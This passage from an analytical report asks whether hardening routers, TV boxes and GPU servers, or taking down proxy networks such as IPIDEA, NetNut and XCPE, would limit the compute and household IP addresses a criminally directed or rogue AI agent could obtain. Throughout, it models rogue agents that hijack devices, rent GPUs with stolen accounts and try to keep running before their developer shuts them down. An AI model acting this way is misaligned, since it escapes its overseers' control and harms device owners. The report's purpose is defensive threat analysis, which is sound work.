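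Better security at Hugging Face might have prevented the break-in there, but it wouldn't have reduced the agents' inference compute. Securing routers and office servers wouldn't have reduced it in any of the three cases either. The sample is biased because developers can disclose only what they notice, and they are more likely to notice an agent on their own hardware than one that has left.

### Whether paid compute makes agents easier to stop

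Defenders of hardening can reply that they would rather have agents in rented data centres than on hijacked machines. The company renting out the GPUs holds records and can close the account, slow the GPUs down or, in an emergency, cut their power. Authorities cleaning up hijacked machines have to deal with other people's property. The US Justice Department, for example, needed a search and seizure warrant to remove malware from hundreds of victims' systems.

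Some experience supports this reply. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Detection took roughly ten days, and Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. By contrast, the second ShadowRay campaign, on hijacked GPU clusters, may have run for more than a year before researchers discovered it.

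Anthropic could examine the attackers' requests because they were using its model, but most companies that rent out GPUs can't do this. A company that rents out an empty server sees how busy the GPUs are and whether the customer pays. An agent running an open-weight model there may look like any small business running one. Even a developer hosting its own agents can be slow to notice, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face breach.

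The reply is therefore strongest when hardening pushes an agent towards a large cloud company that keeps good records and answers complaints. It is much weaker for a cryptocurrency marketplace, whose records may lead only to a wallet, and for stolen accounts, whose records name the victim. Hardening alone doesn't determine which of these an agent will choose. Customer checks at the smaller providers would influence that choice more, but the American rules so far leave out almost every customer an agent might pretend to be.

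Losing the open servers would barely affect an offender who already rents GPUs. It would matter more to a rogue agent that has no money and has lost access to its developer's hardware, because a free GPU might keep it running long enough to earn something. Hardening would do most to limit the agent's compute during that period, which could be short if it needs only $200 to rent a gaming card for a month.

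## Whether closing one source reduces the total

When defenders close one source, how much an agent loses depends on what else it can reach and how many machines it needed. Residential proxies are the best test of this because in 2026 Google and its partners, sometimes with police help, disrupted three large suppliers of hijacked household internet addresses while several companies were measuring the market.

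### Weakest links, thresholds and substitutes

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, formalized for public goods the saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link. Under his weakest-link rule, a community receives only the smallest of its members' contributions, not the sum that economists had usually assumed. For example, if each landowner on an island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch adds no protection.

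If every computer on an organisation's network, such as a hospital's, can reach every other one, an agent needs only one unpatched machine to get in, so securing 99 out of 100 may not keep it out.

Taking over one insecure camera doesn't give an agent control of the world's other household devices. An agent that wants such devices needs a certain number of them, and it rarely matters which ones. In this kind of threshold system, hardening has no effect on the agent until fewer vulnerable devices remain than it needs. After that, each additional device hardened reduces the computing power it can get.

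The effect of securing GPU servers depends on what defenders want to achieve. If they want to limit how many copies of an agent can run, and the agent would use every GPU it could find, each GPU they secure reduces the number of copies, and these reductions add up. But if they want to stop the agent from surviving at all, they fail if they overlook even one server it can use.

The substitution model describes how an agent chooses between channels, such as hijacking a server, renting one or logging in with a stolen key. It fits the whole set of channels better than either of the other models. Defenders can close one channel completely and still have little effect on an agent that can use another.

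A threshold system also gives owners little reason to act. The owner of one hijackable TV box among two million knows that replacing it will make no difference unless nearly everyone else does the same, whereas the landowner with the lowest stretch of flood wall has a reason to raise it because his own land floods too. Leaving a shared cost to others, which economists call free riding, would probably stop voluntary hardening well short of the threshold.

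### What an agent pays when a channel closes

Suppose that an agent needs a fixed amount of some resource. The cheapest channel costs *c*₁ per unit, the next costs *c*₂, and so on. The agent takes as much as it can from the cheapest channel before moving to the next. If it was getting *x* units from the first channel when defenders closed it, and the second has that much to spare, the agent's costs rise by at most

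*x* × (*c*₂ − *c*₁).

They may rise by less, because the agent can also choose to use fewer units. If the second channel has only *y* units to spare and there is no third channel, the agent has to do without the other *x* − *y*. The share it replaces, *q* in the first section's formula, is then *y*/*x*.

A comparison of the channels through which an agent can get computing power has to count the agent's working time, the jobs it loses when a machine disappears and the risk of discovery, as well as the price. It also has to exclude any channel the agent can't use. Two agents can therefore face the same prices and have very different options.

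Some agents have a fixed budget rather than a fixed need. When the price rises by half, the same money buys a third less.

The formula also treats *c*₂ as constant, which is reasonable for one small customer. But after a large takedown, thousands of customers look for a new supplier at once and may push up that supplier's price, even for people who never used the closed channel.

### Why hardening might have to reach 95%

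Suppose there are 20 million devices of some kind, 2 million of them are hijackable, and an agent needs 100,000 at once. The agent starts with 20 times as many as it needs. Hardening half of the hijackable devices leaves it with 10 times as many, and hardening 90% leaves it with twice as many. It has too few only if hardening removes more than 95%, which would reduce the hijackable share of all the devices from 10% to below 0.5%.

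The fewer devices an agent needs, the more of the pool hardening must remove to constrain it. SocksEscort, for example, had only about 8,000 infected routers on offer shortly before it closed. An agent that needed only that many would be unaffected until hardening had removed 99.6% of the pool.

But the example also overstates how easily the agent can get computing power, because it assumes that every device is switched on and free to take. If half of the devices are switched off at any time, the agent needs 200,000 hijackable devices to have 100,000 running, and hardening starts to limit it once 90% of devices are hardened. If rival gangs also hold three-quarters of the devices and the agent can't evict them, that threshold falls to 60%. However, an agent that can pay the rivals regains access to their devices, and proxy services already sell such access.

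### Hijacked and rented GPUs

The price gap is easier to estimate for GPUs. Suppose an agent runs 100 copies of a model with about 30 billion parameters, each on a hijacked GPU that costs it nothing, and defenders then secure all 100 GPUs. Renting a gaming card that can run the same model costs about $200 a month, so replacing all 100 GPUs would cost the agent about $20,000 a month.

An offender who earns more than $20,000 a month from the agents can pay to keep all 100 running. One with $5,000 a month can keep 25, and a rogue agent with no money can keep none. The same hardening therefore reduces the number of copies by 0%, 75% or 100%, depending on how much money is available.

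Prices matter more when the next source has little hardware left. If only 60 gaming cards were available, the offender would have to run the other 40 copies on something more expensive. An H100 can hold about three copies, so he would need 14 H100s at about $35,000 a month, plus $12,000 for the cards. His bill would be $47,000 instead of $20,000. The GPU shortage of 2026 makes such a jump more plausible than it would be in a normal market, at least for an offender who wants a lot of hardware.

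### IPIDEA closes and NetNut grows

In late January 2026, Google and its partners used legal action to take down IPIDEA's control domains and marketing sites. Paganini (2026) reports in *Google targets IPIDEA in crackdown on global residential proxy networks* that IPIDEA's app kits all relied on the same pool of about 7,400 control servers, despite their different brand names. Google said it had cut the number of available devices by millions. John Hultquist, chief analyst of its threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News (2026) that the action had "effectively pulled the rug out from under a global marketplace".

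IPIDEA's customers had a close substitute in NetNut. Synthient's Benjamin Brundage told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that NetNut was on par with IPIDEA in daily traffic, quality, size and price per gigabyte, and that it became much more popular after the IPIDEA takedown. In the model's terms, the price gap was close to zero and the second channel, NetNut, had spare capacity.

Infected devices moved to other sellers too. On 25 January, the day before the takedown, Santos saw 302,238 devices infected with Vo1d malware working as IPIDEA exit nodes. They made up 55% of the Vo1d infections visible to his company, Bitsight. The other 247,000 or so were idle or working for somebody else. On 15 February, while IPIDEA's shops were closed, he counted at least 429,687 in other companies' services. If the botnet hadn't grown, about 180,000 devices had moved to a new seller within three weeks, although some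 of them may have been on sale in both places all along.

IPIDEA's own services reappeared in Bitsight's data on about 25 February, with 2.24 million exit nodes on the first day, compared with a peak of 2.8 million before the takedown. Bitsight could not observe IPIDEA for the preceding 24 days because its prepaid data had run out and the websites where it would have bought more were offline, so the gap does not show that the whole network was down. Santos concludes that the takedown mainly damaged the storefront and left the same people in control of the botnets.

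Google Threat Intelligence Group explains such recoveries differently. It has observed that proxy companies that lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and become resellers. If most of the 2.24 million nodes belonged to rivals, IPIDEA's return added little to the total supply, and the takedown did more lasting damage than the recovery suggests. IPIDEA came back with nearly 300,000 Vo1d infections, almost the same number as before, which fits Santos's account better. But it could have bought those from rivals too, so the count doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

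### What disappeared with NetNut

On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains and Google disabled accounts that NetNut used to control devices. According to Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026), NetNut had about 1.27 million addresses an hour when the news broke. The count fell below half its normal level by the next morning and below 1% on 4 July. NetNut had recovered from its June outages within hours, but this time it didn't.

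Layer3 Intel searched other networks for the 33 million addresses it had seen on NetNut in the 30 days before the takedown, and found just over half of them in the 14 days after it. Home addresses change constantly, so many would have vanished anyway. To allow for this, the company repeated the analysis as if the takedown had happened on 4 June, when NetNut was operating normally.

| Last seen on NetNut | Found on other networks, June comparison | Found on other networks after the takedown |
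|---|---|---|
| 1–2 days before | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 3–6 days before | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| 7–13 days before | 49.3% | 46.5% |
| 14–30 days before | 37.1% | 35.2% |

The June column shows that other companies were already selling most of NetNut's addresses before the FBI closed it. At June's rates, 17.96 million of the addresses should have turned up elsewhere, and 16.90 million did. Layer3 Intel therefore estimates that the takedown removed about 1.06 million addresses, or 3% of those it had seen on NetNut that month, and calls this a rounding error in a market of more than 70 million.

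That estimate is probably too low. Both columns count only addresses that appeared on other networks. An address that only NetNut sold is missing from the June column because no other network had it, and from the July column because no network had it. The calculation then treats its loss as normal turnover. Among the freshest addresses, the real loss could be anywhere from Layer3 Intel's 7.5% (465,000 addresses) to 21% (1.3 million), the share that didn't reappear after the takedown. Even at the top of this range, nearly four-fifths of the freshest addresses were still for sale.

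Matching addresses can also mislead, because an address that reappears may lead to a different device in the same home or to another customer of the same mobile company. The June comparison is subject to the same error, so most of it should cancel out. Layer3 Intel also argues that Google chooses its targets to protect its search business, but this doesn't follow from the measurements.

Google announced that it had reduced NetNut's pool by millions of devices. NetNut lost almost everything, but the market as a whole may have lost much less, because competitors kept selling most of the same addresses.

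### Supply and prices by the end of the year

The third disruption targeted XCPE, malware that had infected more than 1.3 million TV boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) attributes it to Videostrong, a manufacturer that made money by letting criminal affiliates load their own software onto the boxes. In late October, Google and its partners shut down XCPE's control servers and those of the affiliates. They expect this to cut off at least 10 million more devices that the affiliates had infected by other routes. That figure is Google's own forecast, and nobody has yet published a count to check it against.

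Several proxy services, including NetNut and Honeygain, had been getting devices through XCPE. Oxylabs, which developed Honeygain's software, says it has no record of Videostrong but did find a supplier linked to the malware. In a statement added to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), it said that this supplier provided less than 1% of its addresses. If that is correct, one of the largest operations against infected TV boxes barely reduced the supply of addresses at one of the proxy companies it affected.

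IPinfo's *Inside Japan's Residential Proxy Networks and the Challenges of Detecting Abuse* (2026) provides the most recent measurement of total supply. The worldwide pool of addresses that IPinfo observes shrank by about 3% between August and November, while the number of Japanese addresses rose by about 40%. IPinfo's figures for Japan's share imply that the worldwide pool fell from roughly 43 million addresses to 42 million.

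The comparison starts in August, after the NetNut seizure, so the 3% excludes any supply that disappeared in July. Its last measurement covers the 30 days to 8 November, most of them before the XCPE takedown. The market didn't rebound or collapse during the autumn, but no public series tracks it with one method from January to December.

If the takedowns had made household addresses scarce, prices should have risen. Prices were falling quickly before the takedowns. Plisio's *Best Rotating Residential Proxies and Proxy Market Guide* (2026), a payment company's article that relays another firm's market research, puts the median price for a small package at about $4 per gigabyte in 2025, down 53% in a year. Santos gives a typical price of about $3 in early 2026. There is no comparable figure for the months after July, so the claim that takedowns raised prices is untested.

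Only a very large price increase would matter to an agent anyway. An agent that sends 10 gigabytes a month through household addresses pays $30 at Santos's price. Doubling the price would add $30, which is small next to the $200 monthly rent for a gaming card.

Investors don't seem to expect a shortage of addresses. In October, Oxylabs and Honeygain became part of a new group called Source, which raised $130 million at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion. But the investors may have been counting on more takedowns to send rivals' customers to Source.

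### Kimwolf and the value of closing a route everywhere

The Kimwolf botnet spread through a gap in proxy companies' restrictions. Dozens of proxy companies closed the gap after Synthient published its research in January. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Kimwolf then broke up into much smaller botnets, whose attacks network operators found far easier to handle.

It probably helped that Kimwolf's operators used their devices to flood targets with traffic. Such attacks need a great many devices under one controller, so splitting the botnet could leave each part with too few, even if the total hardly changed. It probably also helped that dozens of companies closed the same gap, which left the operators fewer places to move to. Resellers were much slower to act, according to Brundage, so the route stayed partly open.

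A rogue agent that wanted a few thousand addresses would have lost little from Kimwolf's break-up, since any of the smaller botnets could still supply them.

Google Search may also be trying to affect every seller at once by making proxy addresses less useful. Layer3 Intel says Google has started showing a puzzle to visitors who arrive from known proxy addresses with no browsing history. The evidence that this works is thin. A service that collects Google's search results has become slower, but its public status page doesn't give a reason.

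### Absorbed demand or rising costs

Santos is the most pessimistic, arguing that whenever one service closes, another inevitably absorbs the demand. Earlier takedowns partly support this view. In December 2023, Bitsight led an operation against a botnet of more than 250,000 machines that supplied the proxy service ProxyAM. ProxyAM's customers began leaving for competitors, so in 2024 it changed its name and started getting devices from other proxy providers. Another operation, in October 2023, disrupted a fraud network built on BadBox, but BadBox has since grown from tens of thousands of devices to millions.

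"Inevitably" is still too strong. BadBox kept growing after one takedown, but the takedown may have slowed it, since nobody knows how many devices it would have infected otherwise. Santos himself credits the later joint campaign against BadBox 2.0 by Google, internet providers and others with substantially reducing its size and forcing a change of operator.

Most of the optimists took part in the takedowns. Gavin Reid of HUMAN, a security company that worked on the XCPE case, argues in Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) that interrupting the criminals' income raises their costs and weakens their reason to build such networks. Charley Snyder, who heads Google's disruption operations, makes much the same claim in Plume's *Industry Takedown of Botnet Hidden in More Than 1.3 Million TV Set-Top* (2026), but neither gives a figure.

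Some operators clearly did suffer consequences. The share price of Alarum, NetNut's parent company, fell by about 67% in a week, although AIMultiple reports that Alarum disputes the allegations. Google has banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices. A manufacturer or a company with shareholders has a lot to lose, so the next one might decide that hijacked devices aren't worth the risk. An anonymous gang has less to fear and may have plenty of money for rebuilding. For example, 911 S5, a botnet that the FBI dismantled in 2024, had brought in about $99 million.

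The pessimists have the better evidence about an agent that wants addresses now, because most of the supply survived every measured takedown. The optimists' case depends on whether people will keep building these networks over several years, which can't be settled with one year of data. Google Threat Intelligence Group itself says that a lasting disruption would have to target several interconnected providers.

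A takedown removes a seller but usually leaves the infected device in the home. XCPE's main component, for instance, reinstalls itself after a restart, so deleting the app doesn't clean the box. Hardening a device, by securing or replacing it, withdraws it from every seller at once. The difference could be large, because IPinfo found that Japanese proxy addresses appeared in about five services on average. Hardening would therefore probably achieve more per device than the takedowns suggest. But criminals can replace a hardened device with another hijackable one as long as enough remain.

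### Agents with few substitutes

| Agent | If it loses hijacked GPUs | If it loses one proxy network |
|---|---|---|
| Criminally directed, with a paying offender | Rents, at a higher cost | Buys from a rival |
| Rogue, with some income or stolen accounts | Rents, or uses an account until someone closes it | Buys from a rival |
| Rogue, with no money, accounts or helper | May have nowhere to run | Has to hijack devices itself or do without |
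| Rogue, still on its developer's hardware | Loses little or nothing | Depends on whether it can pay |

Some GPU marketplaces ask for little beyond cryptocurrency, and Proxyway reports that even NetNut didn't require a real name. An agent with a few hundred dollars and no identity documents therefore has substitutes for both resources, while one with no money has very few.

A gang that loses its servers can look for new ones the following week because its members are still there, but a rogue agent can look for a substitute only while a copy of it is running somewhere. If its developer shuts it down before it finds another host, it can't earn money, steal a key or ask anyone for help.

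Hardening GPU servers could therefore stop such an agent altogether, but only if defenders had closed nearly every free server before it went looking.

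## How long insecure devices stay in use

Hardening shuts rogue agents out of hijackable devices only as fast as owners update, secure or replace the devices. Owners can't update many household devices because the manufacturers have stopped issuing fixes, and some of these stay in use for more than ten years afterward.

### Three dates in a device's life

A device reaches its end of sale when the maker stops selling it, its end of support when the maker stops issuing security updates, and its end of use when its last owner stops using it. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, counts a device as unsupported once its maker no longer looks for or fixes defects in its software. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers* (2025) uses "end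 of life" for a device that the maker no longer sells or supports, without separating end of sale from end of support.

The period that matters most to a rogue agent is between the end of a device's support and the end of its use, because flaws discovered then are never patched. If a maker updates a router until 2023 and its owner uses it until 2031, any flaw discovered in those last eight years is permanent.

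An intruder can hijack an unsupported device only if it has a flaw the intruder can reach, but this becomes more likely as the device ages. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of attacks on connected devices, includes a home router that Netgear stopped supporting in 2011. The router's final software contained a flaw that became public only in 2024, so every unit still in use had been exposed for 13 years.

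### Counting unsupported devices

The best evidence that devices last this long comes from old models still in use. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports results from a Japanese service that checks people's connected devices for security problems. The risky devices it could identify included 106 models of router, storage box, camera and firewall. Forty-two of these models, dating from 2007–2016, no longer had support. Some owners were therefore probably using equipment more than ten years old. But people who check their own security aren't typical, and a list of models doesn't show how long the median device lasts.

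*A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (2021) compared device models found online with the support dates their makers had announced. It found 293,478 active devices from 73 unsupported models, mostly routers, followed by cameras. The total stayed stable for 39 weeks.

More recent counts range widely because they measure different things:

| Source | Count | How the researchers identified the devices |
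|---|---|---|
| *A Measurement Study* | 293,478 devices | Models past the makers' announced support dates |
| Yaben (2024) | Over 1 million addresses | Two weeks of scans for neglected, obsolete and abandoned devices, using eight communication protocols |
| *TORCHLIGHT* | About 12.71 million devices | Text typical of vulnerable products, in a search engine for internet-connected devices |
| Shadowserver | Over 57,500 addresses | An end-of-life tag in its reports on exposed web services |

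The largest figure is more than 200 times the smallest. The largest includes products that still have support, and text that identifies a product may not show whether the owner has installed an update. The smallest comes from one of the many kinds of scan run by Shadowserver, a nonprofit that warns network owners about exposed equipment. None of the four figures measures the share of all routers in use that lack support.

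Internet scans also miss most devices behind a router. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are losing track of the devices inside their networks* describes an analysis of 25,000 business cameras, of which 40% had at least one known vulnerability but only about 3% were exposed to the internet. If home cameras are similar, a scan would miss nearly all of them. Devices behind a router are harder to hijack than exposed ones, but the Kimwolf botnet reached some through proxy software already running in the home.

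### The FBI's warning about old routers

On 7 May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were turning unsupported routers into proxies. They broke in using a new variant of TheMoon, malware that researchers first found on routers in 2014. The routers had remote administration switched on, which lets someone change the settings from outside the home. TheMoon doesn't need a password, so a strong one would not have kept it out. Attackers can also instruct an infected router to look for others.

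WaterISAC's *Cyber Criminal Services Target End-of-Life Routers to Launch Attacks* (2025) describes a companion notice about 5Socks and Anyproxy, two services that sold access to such routers. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that police appeared to have seized both services' domains. That would have shut down the sites but not replaced any of the routers.

The FBI advised owners to replace unsupported routers if possible, and also to switch off remote administration and restart the device. Switching off remote administration needs no help from the maker, so owners can partly harden even an old router. The FBI also said that routers from 2010 or earlier probably no longer receive updates. That might falsely reassure owners of newer routers, because the Japanese service found unsupported NEC routers from as late as 2016.

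### Why people keep them

A home router still connects to the internet after its support ends, so its owner notices no change and has little reason to pay to protect strangers. Professionals think similarly. *New CISA guidance provides guardrails for end-of-support* (Higgins, 2026) quotes Scott Montgomery of the software company Island on why organisations keep old network equipment: "If it ain't broke, don't fix it."

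Many owners also don't know that support has ended, since routers have no expiry date printed on them. In the Japanese study, users warned about an unsupported device fixed the problem at a high rate. They were much less likely to fix an exposed Telnet service, an old and insecure way of logging in to a device remotely. This suggests that more old devices stay in use because owners don't know support has ended than because they refuse to replace them, at least among people who care enough to run a security check. An instruction to replace a device is also easy for anyone to understand.

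Second-hand sales keep a device in use longer without extending its support period. The seller may buy a safer router, but the old one moves to another home, so the number of unsupported devices in use doesn't fall. The new owner is also even less likely to know the router's age.

Many households use a router that their internet provider owns or supplies, so they may be unable to update or replace it themselves. The provider can replace thousands of routers at once, but it would pay for the new ones, and most of the benefit would go to other people. Replacement could therefore be very fast or very slow, depending on whether anyone makes the provider act.

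### Waiting for old devices to disappear

Suppose there are 10 million unsupported, hijackable devices, no new ones join them, and each has the same chance of going out of use in any year. If half are gone after five years, the share left after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/5). After four years 57% remain, and after ten years 25%, or 2.5 million devices.

The five-year median is an assumption, since none of the studies above measured one. The table gives the results for shorter and longer lives.

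| Median remaining life | Left after 4 years | Left after 10 years | Time until 5% are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 10% | 13 years |
| 5 years | 57% | 25% | 22 years |
| 8 years | 71% | 42% | 35 years |

Five years may be an underestimate. At that rate, the number of devices in *A Measurement Study* should have fallen by about 10% over 39 weeks, but the paper describes it as stable. This is only weak evidence that devices are retired more slowly, because a modest decline might still count as stable and some old units may have come online for the first time.

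The last column uses the 95% threshold from the previous section's example. If defenders relied on ordinary retirement with a five-year median, the agent in that example would be unaffected for more than two decades.

### How new devices refill the pool

Devices also join the pool of insecure ones. Some are insecure when new, such as cheap cameras that all share one password or TV boxes with proxy software installed at the factory. Others are reputable products whose support has just ended.

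With a five-year median, a pool of 10 million loses devices at a rate of about 1.39 million a year, so an inflow of that size cancels retirement completely. Smaller inflows let the pool shrink, but only to about 7.2 times the number of devices that arrive each year. These figures assume that new arrivals last as long as the devices already there:

| New hijackable devices per year | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
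|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 million | 2.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 200,000 | 6.4 million | 3.6 million | 2.0 million |
| 1 million | 8.8 million | 7.9 million | 7.4 million |
| 1.39 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Defenders would have to keep the inflow below about 69,000 devices a year to get the pool below 500,000, or 5% of its starting size. The worldwide inflow is probably far higher, since BadBox alone spread to millions of devices within about three years. Minimum security rules for new products could reduce the inflow but wouldn't affect the devices people already own.

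Longer support would reduce the number of unsupported devices in use. If people buy 10 million routers a year and use each one for three years after its support ends, 30 million unsupported routers will be in use at any time. If makers supported every router for one more year, and owners kept them no longer than before, the number would eventually fall to 20 million.

Servers, by contrast, can often move to a supported software version without new hardware. Trovato et al. (2026) scanned the internet for servers running unsupported software and still found many. An easy fix evidently does not guarantee that operators will apply it, as the exposed Ollama servers also showed. But most of those servers disappear within weeks or months. The insecure devices that stay in use for decades are mainly household equipment, which supplies IP addresses rather than compute.

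### Ordering agencies to replace old equipment

A government can order owners to replace equipment much sooner than they otherwise would. On 5 February 2026, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which connect a network to the outside world. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* (2026), the order gave agencies three months to report which devices on a CISA list they owned, 12 months to remove those devices, and 18 months to remove all other unsupported edge devices. Within 24 months, agencies must also have a permanent process for finding and removing devices before support ends.

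If half of the devices are retired within five years, ordinary retirement would remove 19% of them in 18 months. CISA wants to remove all of them, with exemptions that include services agencies buy through an approved federal marketplace and equipment that controls physical machinery. The permanent process may be worth more than the one-off removal, because it would keep insecure devices from accumulating again.

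No public compliance figures for this directive seem to exist yet, and the first removal deadline is in February 2027. In October 2026, federal security officials were running a sprint to see how quickly agencies could deal with unsupported edge devices with the resources they had, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026). Two older requirements suggest that many agencies will be late.

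A CISA directive on cloud security gave federal agencies until June 2025 to comply. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline and that 78 still hadn't complied by February 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that CISA lacked the authority to enforce its directives. An agency counted as non-compliant if it missed any mandatory policy, so non-compliant agencies may have made a lot of partial progress. However, many of those policies required agencies to change settings, which is usually cheaper than replacing hardware.

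The other was a White House requirement for agencies to list their networked devices by September 2024. Only three of 22 agencies had a list by that December. *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, found that 15 had one by September 2026 and that seven met all the requirements. Part of the difficulty is finding the devices. The housing department's new tracking system found more than 160 devices that the old one had missed, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026).

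Money is another obstacle. A commentator named Bell told ClearanceJobs that the edge-device directive came without funding and that some agencies would have to choose between compliance and other priorities. Montgomery expects some agencies to seek waivers instead of replacing equipment.

Even if agencies are two years late, they will probably remove old equipment much faster than households do, because they have technical staff, a written order and a list from CISA of what to look for. The list isn't public. CISA official Nick Andersen said it covered devices common in the federal government, and that other owners should ask their vendors about support (Federal News Network, *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices*, 2026). The directive doesn't remove any home routers, so it would mainly deny a rogue AI agent access to government networks.

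### The American restrictions on foreign-made routers

On 23 March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of consumer router made outside the United States, unless the maker obtains an exception. The restriction covers home and small-office equipment, not the larger routers that companies use, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026). It depends on where a router was made, regardless of how secure the router is.

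The FCC's restriction on routers didn't include a recall, so it removes no devices already in use. Households can keep the routers they have, as Mondaq's *Firewall Up* (2026) explains, and shops can still import and sell models that were already approved. The restriction also doesn't cover TV boxes or cameras, which account for many of the insecure devices coming into use.

The larger risk was that the restriction would create unsupported routers. The FCC generally prohibits changes to restricted models, including software updates, and allowed updates only under a temporary waiver. The waiver was originally due to expire on 1 March 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), and after that makers might not have been allowed to fix flaws. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign made drones and routers* (2026)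 reports that on 8 May, after meetings with industry, the FCC extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029.

The extension postpones the problem, since a foreign router bought in mid-2028 could lose its updates within months if the waiver lapses in 2029. Until then, the restriction may lengthen the time that insecure routers stay in use. Shoppers have fewer new models to choose from, so older approved ones may stay on sale longer, and if prices rise, some people will put off replacing their routers. There are no figures yet for either effect. The restriction could shorten the time insecure routers stay in use if makers moved production to the United States and built safer routers there, but nothing in it ensures that the routers would be safer or have longer support.

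### Whether old devices will disappear in time

Buterin had timelines as short as five years in mind when he proposed his rule in January 2025. If no new insecure devices had been added from then on, and the existing ones had stayed in use for a median of five more years, half of them would remain in January 2030. If the pool starts shrinking that way at the end of 2026, about two-thirds will remain in January 2030.

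A longer timeline would reduce the number of insecure devices but still leave many in use. If AI systems far beyond human ability take 15 years to arrive, an eighth of the original pool will be left, or 1.25 million of the 10 million devices in the example. If 200,000 more insecure devices come into use each year, there will be 2.5 million. In either case, an agent that needs 100,000 household addresses would have more than enough.

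Agents also don't have to be very capable to exploit old flaws. The Toronto worm used an open-weight model from 2025 to take over most of a deliberately vulnerable network. Old routers have some of the same weaknesses, which nobody is going to patch. Defenders may already be late in securing these devices, and they won't catch up by waiting for owners to replace them.

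## What hardening programmes have achieved without liability

Governments, internet providers and manufacturers have tried for more than a decade to secure devices faster than owners would on their own. Some programmes warn owners, and others disconnect infected homes, repair devices remotely or regulate what shops can sell. None relies on making owners pay for the harm their devices do to strangers. The largest measured reductions, of more than 90%, come from companies that repaired or shielded a single model they controlled. No programme has achieved a reduction close to that across all of a country's insecure devices.

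### Fixed, reinfected and still infected

Reports on these programmes often merge three outcomes. The remediation rate is the share of compromised or vulnerable devices that somebody cleans or fixes within a stated period. The reinfection rate is the share of cleaned devices that intruders take over again. The compromise rate is the share of all devices of one type that intruders control at a given time.

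Most infected devices can be cleaned up without the overall level of infection falling. Mirai is a family of malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar devices, often by trying factory-set passwords. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) found that 74% of the Mirai infections in one group of homes disappeared within 14 days, although nobody had warned the owners. But the overall level of Mirai infections in the traffic they monitored stayed roughly constant, because new infections replaced the old ones.

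If new infections arrive at a steady pace, the number of devices infected at any moment is the number of new infections per day times the average length of an infection in days. With 100 new infections a day lasting ten days each, 1,000 devices are infected at any time. A programme that gets owners to clean their devices within five days on average reduces that to 500. But if intruders respond by infecting 200 devices a day, the total returns to 1,000.

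A rogue agent can also hijack vulnerable devices that nobody has infected yet. Restarting a camera may remove the malware and lower the compromise rate, but it leaves the camera as easy to hijack as before. The 95% threshold in the earlier example applied to hijackable devices, so a programme that only removes malware does little to reach it.

### Warning the owner

Warnings can work well when they reach someone who runs a server. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,359 operators of German websites that were leaking information by mistake. Within a month, 48.9% of the operators who received a warning had fixed the problem, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Letters did better than emails by up to 25 percentage points. Describing the danger in more detail didn't improve the response to emails and sometimes made letters less effective.

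The researchers had collected the operators' addresses by hand, and less than 2% of their messages came back as undeliverable. In some earlier experiments, more than half of the emails bounced, according to *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020). The sender may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) cites one experiment in which the sender made a considerable difference and three in which the difference was small.

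A programme can also look more or less successful depending on what it counts. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes three campaigns to fix a server setting that let strangers change the records that direct visitors to a website. In one, the researchers wrote to 168 national incident-response teams and published statistics that let each team compare itself with the others. By the end of the campaigns, 97.96% of the vulnerable domains were safe, but only 53.59% of the vulnerable servers were. One server can hold the records of many domains, so fixes by a few large operators can raise the first figure a great deal. Both figures also include any servers that operators would have fixed or retired without a warning.

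CISA runs a programme that warns organisations about flaws that ransomware gangs exploit. It sent 1,754 warnings in 2023, and in 852 cases (49%) the organisation then patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline, according to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities*. That rate is almost the same as the German result, but CISA reports no comparison group, and some of these organisations would have acted without a warning.

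CISA also scans the systems of organisations that enrol in a free service, but the results are hard to interpret because the organisations choose to take part. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 60 days to 30 in the two years to August 2024, while enrolment among critical infrastructure organisations nearly doubled to 7,791. Infosecurity Magazine's *Remediation Times Drop Sharply as Cyber Hygiene Take Up Surges* reports that the number of exploitable services per organisation fell from 12 to about eight over the same period.

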